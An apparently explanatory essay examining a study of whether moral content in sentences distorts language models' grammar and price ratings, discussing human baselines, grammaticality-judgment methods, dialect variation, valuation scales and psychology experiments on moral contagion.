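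The analyses of variance in the paper's appendix also treat the four versions of each deed as independent. They test the effect of morality with 56 degrees of freedom, the amount of independent information available to estimate chance variation. An analysis that counted deeds rather than versions would have 14. Researchers could account for this dependence by repeatedly drawing 17 deeds at random, allowing repeats and keeping each deed's four versions together, and recalculating the difference between model and panel each time. In a new study, adding deeds would probably improve the comparison more than adding raters.

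### What the average hides

The correlation of 0.05 describes the panel's averages, and individual raters may be quite different. In this invented example, three people rate the grammar of four sentences and agree about the morality of each deed:

| Sentence | Moral rating | Ana's grammar rating | Ben's grammar rating | Carla's grammar rating | Average grammar rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I returned the lost wallet. | +8 | +9 | +5 | +7 | +7 |
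| I returning lost wallet. | +8 | -5 | -9 | -7 | -7 |
| I kept the lost wallet. | -8 | +5 | +9 | +7 | +7 |
| I keeping lost wallet. | -8 | -9 | -5 | -7 | -7 |
| **Correlation with moral rating** | | **0.27** | **-0.27** | **0** | **0** |

Ana takes off four points when the narrator keeps the wallet. Ben adds four, perhaps because he notices his disapproval and overcorrects. Only Carla ignores the deed, but the average rating is the same as if all three had ignored it.

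Averaging can also hide the influence of moral views on grammar ratings when people disagree about morality. One of the real sentences is "I sheltered refugees in my home despite legal consequences." If people who approve rate its grammar high and people who disapprove rate it low, the two effects may cancel out in the average. Few of the other deeds are as open to dispute, so such disagreement probably explains little of the low correlation.

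An influence on only a minority of raters would still show up in the average, but it would look small. The 0.8-point difference calculated above could arise if everyone rated sentences about bad deeds slightly lower, or if one person in ten rated them 8 points lower and everyone else ignored the deed. In the second case, some raters would be badly confusing morality with grammar.

The study's data can't distinguish these cases because nobody rated both qualities. If the same people had rated both, researchers could calculate a correlation for each person and count how many were above a model's 0.46. That would also be a closer comparison, since the moral and grammar ratings behind the model's correlation both come from a single model.

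Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, warns against assuming that a language model represents the average human, partly because developers design models to do better than average people. His warning is about using models in place of human participants, but it also applies to comparing models with a panel of raters. A model can be far from the panel's average and still be within the range of individual people, which can only be found from individual results.

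Separate groups also have advantages. When the same people give both ratings, someone who has just judged a deed may find it harder to ignore when rating the grammar, and someone who guesses the study's purpose may take special care to keep the two judgments apart. Researchers could reduce both problems by holding the surveys at least a week apart and varying which comes first.

They would also have to allow for the noise in each person's result. With 34 sentences per person, the 95% margin of error for a correlation near zero is about ±0.35, so a real participant with Ana's 0.27 might not be influenced by morality at all. Fitting one statistical model to everyone's data could separate this noise from real differences between people and estimate how large those differences are.

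### Whether people and models answered the same question

The comparison also depends on whether the questions measure the same thing in the panel and the model. The prompts in the study's appendix match the survey instructions almost word for word, but the main text of the first preprint words the grammar scale differently, from "the most ungrammatical and syntactically incorrect" to the most grammatical. People would probably treat the two versions alike, but Lin points out that models can be very sensitive to changes in wording that seem trivial to people. If a model's correlation changed much between the two wordings, a single comparison with the panel would be weak evidence about the model in general.

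People and models were both told to count errors. This instruction steers people away from general impressions, but it also makes a model's low scores harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 7B may confuse the two kinds of value, or it may distinguish them but follow the instruction poorly. Removing the instruction for both people and models would help to separate these explanations. If people's correlation then rose towards the model's, the original gap would largely reflect how well each follows instructions.

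People also saw one sentence at a time, while models received random lists of ten. Cho and colleagues say that the lists help models anchor their ratings and mirror the human survey. But a list lets a model compare a kidney donation directly with an attack on a crowded venue, which might strengthen the influence of morality on its ratings. It also puts grammatical and ungrammatical sentences side by side, which might strengthen the influence of grammar. Running the models again with one sentence per prompt would show whether either effect matters.

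A model and a human rater may also differ in how they use the scale. Suppose a model lowers its ratings for bad deeds by 4 points, as Ana does, but separates correct from incorrect sentences by only 8 points, compared with her 14. Its ratings for the four wallet sentences might be 6, -2, 2 and -6. Its correlation with the moral ratings would be 0.45, compared with Ana's 0.27, although the moral penalty is identical. Researchers should therefore report the penalty in points as well as the correlation.

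A model's repeated answers also tend to vary less than answers from different people. Cho and colleagues ran each rating task 100 times with ten sentences per list, which gives about 15 answers per sentence. That is more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people. If the answers agree closely, the model's average is precise, but this doesn't show how other models would answer or how much people differ.

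### What a study should report about its human raters

Some guidance on human baselines comes from efforts to make AI companies' safety reports easier to check. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI systems have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under their checklist, a report should describe the people who supplied the baseline, their results, how the researchers tested them, and how their test differed from the model's. The standard covers what a report discloses, so a study could meet it fully and still have a weak baseline.

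Companies don't yet report these evaluations consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

The value entanglement study is about a different subject, but the same questions are useful:

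| What to report | What the study provides | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sample and recruitment | Two groups of 67 native English speakers from Prolific | The number excluded, and an explanation of the 41 ratings per sentence |
| Human results | The correlation of 0.05, with averages and standard errors for example sentences | A margin of error for the correlation, and a measure of agreement among raters |
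| How people took the test | Full instructions, random order and three attention checks | The content of the checks |
| Differences from the model's test | Descriptions of both procedures | A test of single sentences against lists of ten |
| Uncertainty in the comparison | *P*-values | The name of the test, and an analysis that groups sentences by deed |
| Reason for any missing human baseline | Retail prices as the alternative for economic value | An explanation of why nobody rated the objects |

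Some of these gaps would take only a sentence to fill. Others need new data, and a small pilot could show which of them are worth filling. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general framework for reporting AI evaluations, recommends piloting an evaluation and calibrating its baselines before the main run. A pilot here could ask a few dozen people to rate both morality and grammar, and give half of them the instruction to count errors. If the correlation between the two ratings stayed close to zero for nearly everyone without the instruction, separate groups and simple averages would probably be enough for the main study.

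## Whether grammar and price should be judged by correct answers or by people's answers

A larger panel would make people's average ratings more precise, but that helps only if people's ratings are the right standard. For grammar, researchers can instead use linguists' classifications or error counts, and for price they can look up what shops charge. Linguists have argued over which standard to use for grammar, and their debate shows that much also depends on how researchers question a model.

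### A dispute over 80 English sentences

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 sentences were grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight points of English grammar, such as the order of adverbs, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical examples of each. They asked about each sentence ten times. The models answered correctly 59.0%, 55.6% and 57.0% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

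Much of the models' error came from a tendency to answer yes. One model, text-davinci-003, answered yes 89.1% of the time, so it accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences and most of the ungrammatical ones. The models' answers were also inconsistent. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers about a sentence differed from the model's more common answer, and the maximum possible is five. Eighty native speakers recruited through Prolific answered more consistently and did much better on the ungrammatical sentences. There was no reliable difference between people and models on the grammatical ones.

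Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same sentences. They argued that asking a model whether a sentence is "grammatically correct" tests its knowledge of that term as well as its knowledge of grammar. They instead used minimal pairs, matching each sentence with a version that differed only in the grammatical feature under test. A model that has learned the rule should assign a higher probability to the grammatical version.

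They also compared the models with people, using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability. The lower a sentence's surprisal relative to its partner's, the more often people accepted it, so the correlations in the last row are negative.

| Test | Standard | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question, as first asked | Linguists' labels | 59.0% correct | 55.6% correct |
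| The same question with the answer keys people had | Linguists' labels | Near chance | Near chance |
| Probabilities within minimal pairs | Linguists' labels | Near-perfect on most phenomena | Near-perfect on most phenomena |
| Difference in surprisal within pairs | Share of people accepting the sentence | *r* = -0.74 | *r* = -0.67 |

In the first three rows, the models go from near chance to near-perfect even though the labels stay the same. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the measurement, rather than from judging the models by ordinary speakers' standards instead of linguists'.

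Dentella and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They wrote that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no result could ever count against the claim that models have human-like language abilities. That is a fair reply to someone who claims that models resemble people in every respect, since people can answer the question and these models couldn't. It is a weaker reply to critics who rely on minimal pairs, a demanding test that could have shown that the models didn't distinguish the sentences.

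Hu and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the prompt that people had seen, and both scored higher than people by the linguists' labels. If the models were compared with human norms instead, being right more often would count as a departure from people.

### Testing grammar without asking for a rating

The distinction between knowing grammar and answering questions about it also matters for value entanglement, because we can't tell from the ratings Cho and colleagues collected whether a bad deed interferes with a model's grasp of grammar or only with the number it reports.

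Minimal pairs could separate these explanations. Suppose a model assigns a surprisal of 30 bits to "I return the lost wallet" and 42 to "I returns the lost wallet", but 36 to "I keep the lost wallet" and 48 to "I keeps the lost wallet". Keeping the wallet adds 6 bits, perhaps because people write about it less often, but the grammatical error adds 12 bits in both cases, so the model is equally sensitive to it in both. If the model still gave the second pair lower grammar ratings, the moral influence would probably enter when it produced the rating.

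Each sentence has to be compared with its partner, because a sentence's probability depends on its topic and length as well as its grammar. A well-formed sentence about selling fake medicine might be less probable than a faulty one about going to the shops. Many of the one-error sentences in the study would work well because they change only one word, as in "they were" and "they was". The versions with more errors often drop or add words, which changes their probability for reasons unrelated to grammar.

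Later studies give further reasons to use more than one test. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) compares ChatGPT with both groups on 148 linguistic phenomena. In three tasks, ChatGPT rated sentences against a reference sentence, rated them on a seven-point scale, and chose the more grammatical of two. Qiu and colleagues attribute their results partly to the tasks and partly to differences between how people and models process language.

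Stability has improved in some models but remains a problem. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) used Dentella and colleagues' measures and found that ChatGPT-4 changed its answers less often than ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. All three were less stable on ungrammatical sentences. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, found that most models scored at or near chance on its hardest grammar items. For a typical model and language, accuracy differed by 0.22 between the best and worst of three runs, about twice what sampling noise would produce. Those items are much harder than "I goes to the store", so the low scores are weak evidence about the 68 moral sentences. The variation suggests that researchers shouldn't judge a model's grammar from one run, and Cho and colleagues' 100 runs per task are a sensible precaution.

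### Grammatical sentences that sound wrong

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of a language, and acceptable if it sounds right to a speaker. Linguists can't observe grammaticality directly, so they usually infer it from acceptability. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), this assumes that people tend to find grammatical sentences more acceptable than ungrammatical ones. The tendency has exceptions, and in those cases a model can't match both the rules and people's judgments.

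One exception is centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. "The book that the student who the teacher had praised wrote was lost" is grammatical but hard to follow. Without "wrote", it is ungrammatical, yet many readers don't notice that a verb is missing. In Dentella and colleagues' data, people were right about such sentences only 47.1% of the time.

In other cases, people may reject the linguists' label. Dentella and colleagues classified some sentences with singular "themselves" as ungrammatical. Hu and colleagues found that one group of raters agreed and another accepted all the sentences, which they interpret as a real difference between speakers. They also report that 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which are labelled ungrammatical. The 43% must be a share of answers rather than people, because only ten people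 rated each phenomenon. With so few raters, the evidence that people disagree is more convincing than the exact percentage.

Dentella and colleagues also claim that people judge acceptability, while models can only provide evidence about grammaticality. They reason that people adjust their judgments to save face or express an identity, and that models have no such needs. If that is right, human ratings are a questionable baseline for a model's ratings, because the two measure different things. But models learn from text written by people with those needs, so models' answers could reflect the same habits even if models lack the motives.

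For the moral sentences, it is important to know whether a sentence's meaning affects how people rate its form. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense. A rater who counts errors should give it full marks, but one who considers how natural it sounds might not.

Cho and colleagues grouped the sentences by the morality of the deed and found no significant effect on their panel's grammar ratings. Because the raters were counting errors, this is stronger evidence about grammaticality than about acceptability.

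The study also didn't vary plausibility separately from morality. Very good and very bad deeds, such as pulling a child from a burning building or attacking a crowded venue, are less common than neutral ones, such as taking the elevator. If raters gave unusual events lower scores, both very good and very bad deeds would score lower, and a correlation with morality might not show the effect.

### Native speakers of different Englishes

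The number of errors in a sentence also depends on which variety of English it is judged against. The study counts one error in "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they was being difficult." That is correct for standard English, but "they was" is ordinary speech in many parts of England and the United States. The study also counts "me colleague's work" as an error, although many speakers in northern England, Ireland and Australia use "me" for "my".

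African American English allows several other forms on the list. Speakers can leave out the possessive ending, as in "my ex-partner parked car", and can say "they parents" for "their parents". They can also omit a form of "be", as in "they being difficult". Linguists who study these varieties say such forms follow their own rules. A panel from one community could therefore judge a sentence well formed while a panel from another found an error in it, and both could be right about their own English.

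The instructions given to participants can hide this difference. Dentella and colleagues note that linguists often tell participants to judge sentences by their own usage and disregard official rules. Cho and colleagues asked for the number of grammatical errors, which probably led many people to apply the rules they learned at school. Someone who says "they was" every day may still mark it wrong in a survey.

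Suppose a new panel accepted "they was", "I takes credit" and "my ex-partner parked car" because of its dialect, and rated each of those three sentences 6 points higher for grammar than the first panel did. All three describe bad deeds, so the correlation between human ratings of morality and grammar would fall. If good and bad deeds average +8 and -8 for morality, neutral deeds average 0, and the grammar ratings have a standard deviation of 7 points, it would fall from 0.05 to about 0.01. Dialect could greatly change the norm for a particular sentence, but it probably can't explain Qwen2.5 7B's correlation of 0.46.

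The error count has another problem that has nothing to do with dialect. Three of the sentences with one supposed error are perfectly good standard English:

- "I donate my kidney to save a stranger's life."
- "I testify against corruption despite threats to my family."
- "I sell counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients."

Each of the three sentences has a present-tense verb where the original has a past-tense one. A rater who saw the sentence alone would have nothing to correct, though the change might look like a mistake beside the original. By the study's labels, a model that gave these sentences full marks would have missed three errors. Researchers who use an external criterion for grammar therefore still need people to check it, preferably people who haven't seen how the sentences were made.

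### Shop prices as the correct answers

People did not rate the objects in MoralEconomic68, Cho and colleagues' second set of sentences, so the economic result compares models' ratings with shop prices rather than with human ratings. It can show that a model's ratings became less accurate inside a story about a good or bad deed, but not that people would have done better. Experiments on what people will pay suggest that moral associations can affect their valuations too.

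Retail price is a reasonable standard for what an object costs, though not an exact one. The nurse's watch, for example, is used and may sell for more or less than a new one. Such differences matter little when the objects in a story range from a $25 Casio to a $7,500 Omega.

People's limited knowledge is a bigger obstacle to replacing prices with human ratings. Most people would probably rank a Ferrari 296 GTB above a Honda Civic, but fewer would know that a shirt by Kiton costs more than one by Brooks Brothers, or that an Arch KRGT-1 is a motorcycle. If a panel undervalued the motorcycle because nobody recognized it, its average would measure familiarity with brands as much as economic judgment. The prompt also describes the model as "an expert judge" of the value of objects, so the closest human counterpart would be a panel of appraisers.

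Researchers could remove the knowledge problem by showing both people and models the price of each object. Both would then convert that price into a score, first for the object alone and later for the object in a story. If the score changed with the deed in the story, ignorance of the price couldn't be the reason.

They would also need a clearer scale, since the one in the study runs to $1,000,000 with no stated spacing. Equal dollar steps put almost every object at the bottom, while logarithmic steps, which each multiply the price by the same factor, spread the objects out more:

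| Object | Retail price | Equal dollar steps | Logarithmic steps from $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casio F-91W watch | $25 | -10.0 | -5.3 |
| Newgate Mr Edwards clock | $179 | -10.0 | -2.5 |
| Seiko Presage watch | $450 | -10.0 | -1.2 |
| Howard Miller Alcott clock | $1,599 | -10.0 | 0.7 |
| Omega Speedmaster watch | $7,500 | -9.9 | 2.9 |

A model that used equal dollar steps and rounded to whole numbers would give all five objects -10. Its answers would be correct, but they wouldn't show which objects were more expensive.

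The first preprint's prompt includes six examples that support the logarithmic reading. It scores a postage stamp at -9, a bottle of wine at -4 and a used car at 3. With logarithmic steps, those scores mean about $2, $63 and $7,900. With equal dollar steps, the stamp would be worth $50,000. The prompt in the later version's appendix has the same scale without the examples, so either reading is possible. Even with logarithmic steps, these five objects span only about 8 of the 20 points, so if the deed shifts a score by a few points, it could hide much of the difference between a cheap object and an expensive one.

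### Comparing a model with itself

Another option is to use the model's own ratings of the objects as the reference. Cho and colleagues did this in the first preprint by asking three models to rate each object without a story. The ratings followed the logarithm of the retail price quite closely, which shows that the models could roughly estimate what the objects cost and could use the scale. When the same objects appeared in the moral sentences, the match was much weaker.

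| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with price, object alone | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Correlation with price, object in a story | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with moral rating, object in a story | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Variation not explained by price, object alone | 39% | 42% | 34% |
| Variation not explained by price or morality, object in a story | 44% | 80% | 82% |

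This comparison doesn't depend on what people know about luxury goods, because each model serves as its own control. But the fall in accuracy could have causes other than moral influence, because the story also adds length, other objects and irrelevant events.

The last two rows help to distinguish these causes. The bottom row comes from the published correlations and the formula for the share of variation that two predictors explain together:

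$$R^2=\frac{r_m^2+r_p^2-2r_m r_p r_{mp}}{1-r_{mp}^2}$$

Here *r<sub>m</sub>* is the correlation between the economic ratings and the moral ratings, *r<sub>p</sub>* is the correlation between the economic ratings and price, and *r<sub>mp</sub>* is the small correlation between the moral ratings and price. The unexplained share is 1 minus *R*².

In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the story hardly changes the unexplained share of the variation. Price explains much less than before, and moral content explains most of what price no longer does. In Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, about four-fifths of the variation has no linear relationship with price or morality, so distraction is probably the larger part of the problem for those two models.

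Results from other models support this interpretation. GPT-4o mini's economic ratings didn't correlate with its moral ratings, but their correlation with price was only 0.48. Gemini 2.0 also showed almost no moral influence, and its correlation with price was 0.41. Cho and colleagues don't report how well these two models rated the objects alone, so we can't tell how much accuracy they lost. Still, Mistral Small 24B's correlation of 0.37 looks less like a sign of moral confusion when Gemini 2.0 scored 0.41 with almost no moral influence.

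Some of the distraction may come from the wording of the question, which refers to "the purchasable good involved in the scenario" even though many stories contain more than one. In one story, the narrator sells counterfeit cancer medicine next to a wall clock. In another, the narrator steals medication from a briefcase. It would be reasonable for a model to rate the medicine, but its low score would look like a moral penalty on the clock or the briefcase. Naming the object in the question would prevent this.

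Morally neutral stories are needed to identify the remaining causes. Suppose three invented models all rate an Omega watch at 3 when they see it alone:

| | Neutral story | Good deed | Bad deed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model distracted by any story | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model affected by any strongly moral deed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that lowers values beside bad deeds | 3 | 3 | -3 |

Without the neutral story, the first two models would look identical, although only the second responds to moral content. The neutral story also shows that the third model penalizes bad deeds instead of rewarding good ones.

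The three neutral stories in MoralEconomic68, about watching television, buying a phone and taking an elevator, are much less dramatic than a kidney donation or an attack on a crowd. A model that reacted to drama would seem to react to morality. Some neutral stories should therefore be dramatic, such as one about surviving an earthquake.

The objects also differ between stories. Watches appear only with the kidney donation, handbags only with the new phone and wall clocks only with the fake medicine, so the effect of the deed can't be distinguished from the effect of the kind of object. Putting the same four watches into good, bad, dull and dramatic stories would separate the two effects, and each rating could be compared with the model's rating of the same watch without a story.

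## Experiments on how moral judgment affects people's other judgments

Cho and colleagues have no human ratings for the watches and wall clocks in their moral sentences, so we don't know whether people would also value a clock less because a crime happens near it. Psychologists have run many experiments on similar cases, using money, clothes and celebrities' possessions, and often find that people want something less once it is connected to wrongdoing. These results apply only partly to the clock, because most of the objects were more closely connected to the wrongdoer and most of the questions weren't about price.

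### Money with a bad history

Money makes a good test because everyone knows what a dollar is worth. In *The Corruption of Value* (2014), Jennifer Stellar and Robb Willer let people fill in up to 70 tickets for a raffle with a $50 prize. They told one group that the money came from the retailer Target, and the other that it came from Walmart and that Walmart had been accused of poor labour practices. Nicholson reports in *Money Is Valued Differently Depending on How It's Earned* that the Walmart group entered significantly fewer tickets.

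The student participants also considered a basket of goods that they would buy with the $50. According to The Stanford Daily's *Study shows morality affects perception of money*, those with the tainted prize thought their money was worth much less. This is harder to defend than entering fewer tickets, because someone who dislikes Walmart's conduct can reasonably put less effort into winning its money, but $50 buys the same groceries wherever it came from. Of all the human results, this is perhaps the most similar to a model giving a low grammar score to a correct sentence about a bad deed.

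The two prizes differed in more than morality, though. Walmart has a reputation for low prices, so its name might have made people think of cheap goods. Comparing Walmart with and without the accusation would rule this out.

Arber Tasimi and Susan Gelman used five scenarios to separate the effect of money's history from the effect of the character of the person offering it (Medical Xpress, 2016). Two scenarios measured participants' ordinary attitudes to money. In two others, participants could take stolen money, either from the thief or from someone who had found it. In the fifth, a thief had the stolen money in his pocket but offered the same amount of clean money from his desk. People were much less likely to want the stolen money, whether the sum was large or small and whether or not taking it was likely to get them into trouble.

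Participants also preferred clean money from the thief to stolen money from someone who had done nothing wrong, according to the Yale Daily News. Tasimi concludes that people attach a moral history to particular notes and coins. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that elementary-school children made the same choice when the sum was one dollar, although individual children varied.

Someone may not want a stolen $100 note but still think it is worth $100. Many of Tasimi and Gelman's participants said they would give tainted money to charity to make up for its history, which only makes sense if the money still buys as much for the charity as any other money. Their answers show that moral judgment affects whether people want the money, but not necessarily how much they think it is worth.

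The theft also directly involves the money, whereas the clock in the sentence about counterfeit cancer medicine is just on display nearby. Nobody stole the clock, bought it with the proceeds or offered it to the rater.

### Possessions of admired and hated people

Auctions provide evidence from people who spent real money. *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions* (Newman and Bloom, 2014) compared the final bids at three estate sales with how much physical contact people would expect the owner to have had with each item. More expected contact went with higher bids for the belongings of well-liked people such as John F. Kennedy, but with lower bids for those of disliked people such as Bernard Madoff, the financier behind a huge fraud.

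Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity* describes the Madoff effect as a slight correlation between contact with him and how far prices fell below the auction house's estimates. Contact made no difference for items that sold for more than $10,000, most of which were jewellery. If people treated background objects in the same way, we would expect moral judgment to affect how they value a $25 clock more than how they value a Ferrari.

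Auction records can't show that contact caused the difference, because things people touch a lot, such as clothes, differ in other ways from things they rarely touch. Newman and Bloom therefore ran an experiment in which people bid on a celebrity's sweater. If the sweater was going to be sterilized first, people bid substantially less for a liked celebrity's sweater but more for a disliked celebrity's. Ordinary worries about hygiene or damage can't explain both changes, since sterilizing does the same thing to either sweater.

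Psychologists use the term contagion for this belief that some essence of a person passes into an object through touch. *Celebrity contagion and the value of objects* (2011), by Newman, Gil Diesendruck and Bloom, had already compared contagion with two other explanations for the value of celebrities' possessions. One was that the object reminds its buyer of the celebrity, and the other was that buyers expect to resell it. The paper found that expected demand played a part, but that contact was the critical factor. Scientific American's *Would You Pay More for Jon Voight's Car?* mentions a watch when describing the study, so the nurse's watch differs mostly in its connection to a person, not in the type of object.

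These findings need a larger test. Chambers (2025), *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, reports that a platform that reviews studies before data collection approved in principle a partial replication of the 2011 experiments. The researchers plan to recruit 1,200 people, several times the original number, and to ask about non-physical contact as well as touch. One reviewer recommended against running the replication, arguing that too few papers had followed up on celebrity contagion to justify the effort. The lack of follow-up seems to me a reason to run it.

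People can like someone for reasons other than moral goodness. They may want Kennedy's sweater because he was famous, handsome or president. The Madoff result is more clearly about morality, but he was also famous, so the effect might be a different size for an unknown criminal.

In *Moral contagion*, Liu, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked people for hypothetical judgments of economic value, which makes their task more like the one Cho and colleagues gave the models. People lowered the value of objects with immoral owners and, to a lesser extent, raised the value of objects with moral ones. In brain scans, the lower values were mainly associated with activity in the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, when an immoral owner's object had a high initial price. A high initial price also increased the influence of part of that region on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which combines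 different values when people make decisions. This suggests that moral information can affect how people arrive at a price, not just how they explain it afterwards.

### Objects that a wrongdoer never touched

*Contamination without contact* (Stavrova, Newman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the effect in the sweater experiments depends on touch. If it does, those experiments would be a poor guide to background objects. Participants saw a picture of a sweater and were told about someone who had either worn it or designed it without touching it. This person was described as either "incredibly moral and a pillar of the community" or evil and recently sent to prison. A comparison group saw the sweater with no description of anyone.

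Participants answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 9, including how much they liked the sweater, how good its quality was and whether they would buy it. The researchers recruited 301 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and excluded 42 who got basic facts about the scenario wrong. That left about 43 in each condition. The average ratings were:

| Connection to the sweater | Moral person | No description | Immoral person |
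|---|---|---|---|
| Wore it | 4.89 | 4.96 | 3.20 |
| Designed it without touching it | 5.14 | 5.10 | 4.25 |

An immoral wearer lowered the rating by 1.69 points compared with a moral one. Dividing this by the standard deviation of individual answers, about 1.77, gives an effect size of 0.96, which is large for a psychology experiment. An immoral designer had about half as much effect. The paper gives effect sizes of 0.44 compared with a moral designer and 0.64 compared with no description, but its averages and standard deviations give about 0.49 and 0.45.

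The difference between wearing and designing wasn't statistically reliable for these ratings (*p* = 0.24), so we can't conclude that touch doubles the effect. The difference was reliable for disgust, which people felt more strongly at the thought of putting on a sweater that an immoral person had worn than one that an immoral person had designed.

The ratings fell for immoral people but didn't rise for moral ones. Psychologists call this negativity bias, and the weaker effect of moral owners in Liu and colleagues' study fits it. If people reacted to the background objects in this way, they would value a watch the same beside a kidney donation as beside an elevator trip, and value it less only beside a bad deed. A model that valued the watch more beside a kidney donation would differ from these people even if it treated bad deeds as they did.

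The combined score also doesn't show whether moral disapproval changed people's opinion of the sweater or only their wish to own it. Five of the six questions are about liking or wanting the sweater, and the sixth is about its quality, which should be the same whoever designed it. People answered all six questions in much the same way, so their quality ratings probably fell too, but only separate results for each question would show this.

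The effect varied widely between people. Stavrova and colleagues asked participants how much of the person's essence the sweater contained. Among participants who scored one standard deviation above average, the gap between the moral and immoral versions was 2.46 points. Among those one standard deviation below average, there was no reliable gap. This fits the contagion theory, but participants answered the essence questions after rating the sweater, and some may have used their answers to justify a dislike they had already expressed.

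Further experiments in the same paper found the effect with music, which nobody can touch. The effect also appeared with immoral designers but not with unhealthy ones, which suggests that people weren't just reacting to an unpleasant thought. The same comparison would be useful with models, because the moral direction in their activations may partly measure pleasantness. If mentioning a patient's sudden illness lowered a model's valuation of a clock as much as mentioning the sale of fake medicine did, the cause would probably be the unpleasantness of the subject, not its immorality.

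A designer still has a stronger connection to a sweater than a fraudster has to a clock on display. *A proximity effect in adults' contamination intuitions* (Kim and Kim, 2011) is the closest match to the clock case. It tested whether adults, like the very young children in earlier research, believe that an object can be contaminated just by being close to something bad. According to Stavrova and colleagues, people rated objects that had been near a murderer as less desirable, even if he hadn't touched them.

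Kim and Kim suggest that people overextend what they know about airborne contamination. It makes sense to avoid food that was near someone with a cough, and people may apply the same caution to objects that were near a murderer. Their experiments make it plausible that people would want the clock a little less. But the participants rated desirability, so we can't infer from the result whether they would also give the clock a lower price.

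### When a lower value is a mistake

Some explanations for these effects make the lower value reasonable. If collectors avoid Madoff's clothes, for example, an appraiser is right to expect a lower price for his jacket. The same reasoning can't justify a lower price for the clock, because a later buyer couldn't know what had happened beside it.

People may also assign a lower value deliberately. *Immorally obtained principal increases investors' risk preference* reviews evidence that people bid less for products from companies they consider morally questionable. Someone who boycotts a company may bid zero for its products while knowing exactly what they sell for.

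Some influence of moral judgment on other judgments is probably part of being a decent person. *Ill Gotten Gains Are Worth Less in the Brain*, from Neuroscience News, describes an experiment in which people in a scanner chose between more money and fewer electric shocks, either for themselves or for someone else. The brain network that tracked the benefit of each option responded less to money earned by shocking others than to money earned by shocking oneself, but only in people who behaved morally. People whose wish for profit was unaffected by the harm it caused would separate moral and non-moral value very well, but most of us wouldn't want to deal with them.

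Contagion is harder to defend because it rests on a false belief, such as that evil can pass into a sweater. Avoiding the sweater would be sensible if that were true, so the mistake is about how objects work, not a confusion between moral value and price. But Stavrova and colleagues also discuss Lindeman and Aarnio's theory that people blur distinct categories, applying what they know about germs to disgusting but harmless things and eventually to immoral people. If that theory is right, contagion is quite close to the conflation that Cho and colleagues attribute to models.

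Two other explanations involve no false belief. Fedotova and Rozin (2018), in *Contamination, association, or social communication*, call them the association account, in which an object is unpleasant because it reminds people of someone, and the social communication account, in which people worry about what using it would signal. Earlier experiments by the same researchers, summarized by Stavrova and colleagues, are evidence that neither explanation is complete. People were less averse to a new copy of *Mein Kampf* than to an English dictionary that Hitler had used, although *Mein Kampf* is the stronger reminder of him. They also preferred to wear gloves when handling a child molester's shirt even if the task was to tear it apart, an act unlikely to signal approval of its owner.

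Association is more plausible for the clock than for the dictionary, since the clock has no other connection with the crime. A person who reads about fake medicine and a clock in the same sentence may feel some distaste for both. That feeling could reasonably affect whether they want the clock on their wall, but it shouldn't affect their estimate of its value in dollars, which is what the models were asked for.

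### American and Indian valuations

How much an object's value depends on the people connected to it also varies between countries. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 American and Indian adults to imagine a machine that makes perfect copies of objects. Each person considered one object and valued both the original and the copy. Two of the objects, a sweater that Kennedy had owned and a painting by a famous artist, were valuable because of a person. The other two, a dinosaur bone and a moon rock, were valuable because they came from a distant time or place.

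Gjersoe and colleagues told participants the original's market value. Participants then estimated the two prices on a slider from $0 to that amount, and rated how much they would like to own each item and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the three answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much more each group valued the original than the copy.

| Object | American respondents | Indian respondents |
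|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's sweater | 49.9 | 10.8 |
| Famous artist's painting | 37.3 | 12.9 |
| Dinosaur bone | 39.6 | 28.0 |
| Moon rock | 30.8 | 32.0 |

Americans valued the real sweater about 50 points above a perfect copy. Indian respondents valued it 11 points above the copy, a gap that wasn't statistically reliable. The gaps for the bone and the rock didn't differ reliably between the countries, but they may not have been equal, since there were only about 30 people for each object in each country. The gap for the bone was 12 points larger in the United States.

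A follow-up with 609 new participants is more convincing. Some Indian respondents might not have known or cared about Kennedy, so this time the sweater belonged to each participant's favourite living celebrity. Indian respondents now valued the original reliably more than the copy, but the gap was again smaller than among Americans. For the bone and the rock, there was again no reliable difference between the countries.

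The experiment also shows how to check for measurement equivalence between two groups. A dollar buys more in India, and people in one country might avoid the ends of a slider more than people in the other, but either difference should have affected responses to all four objects. Since the Indian respondents clearly distinguished the original bone and rock from their copies, they evidently understood the task and were willing to use the scale.

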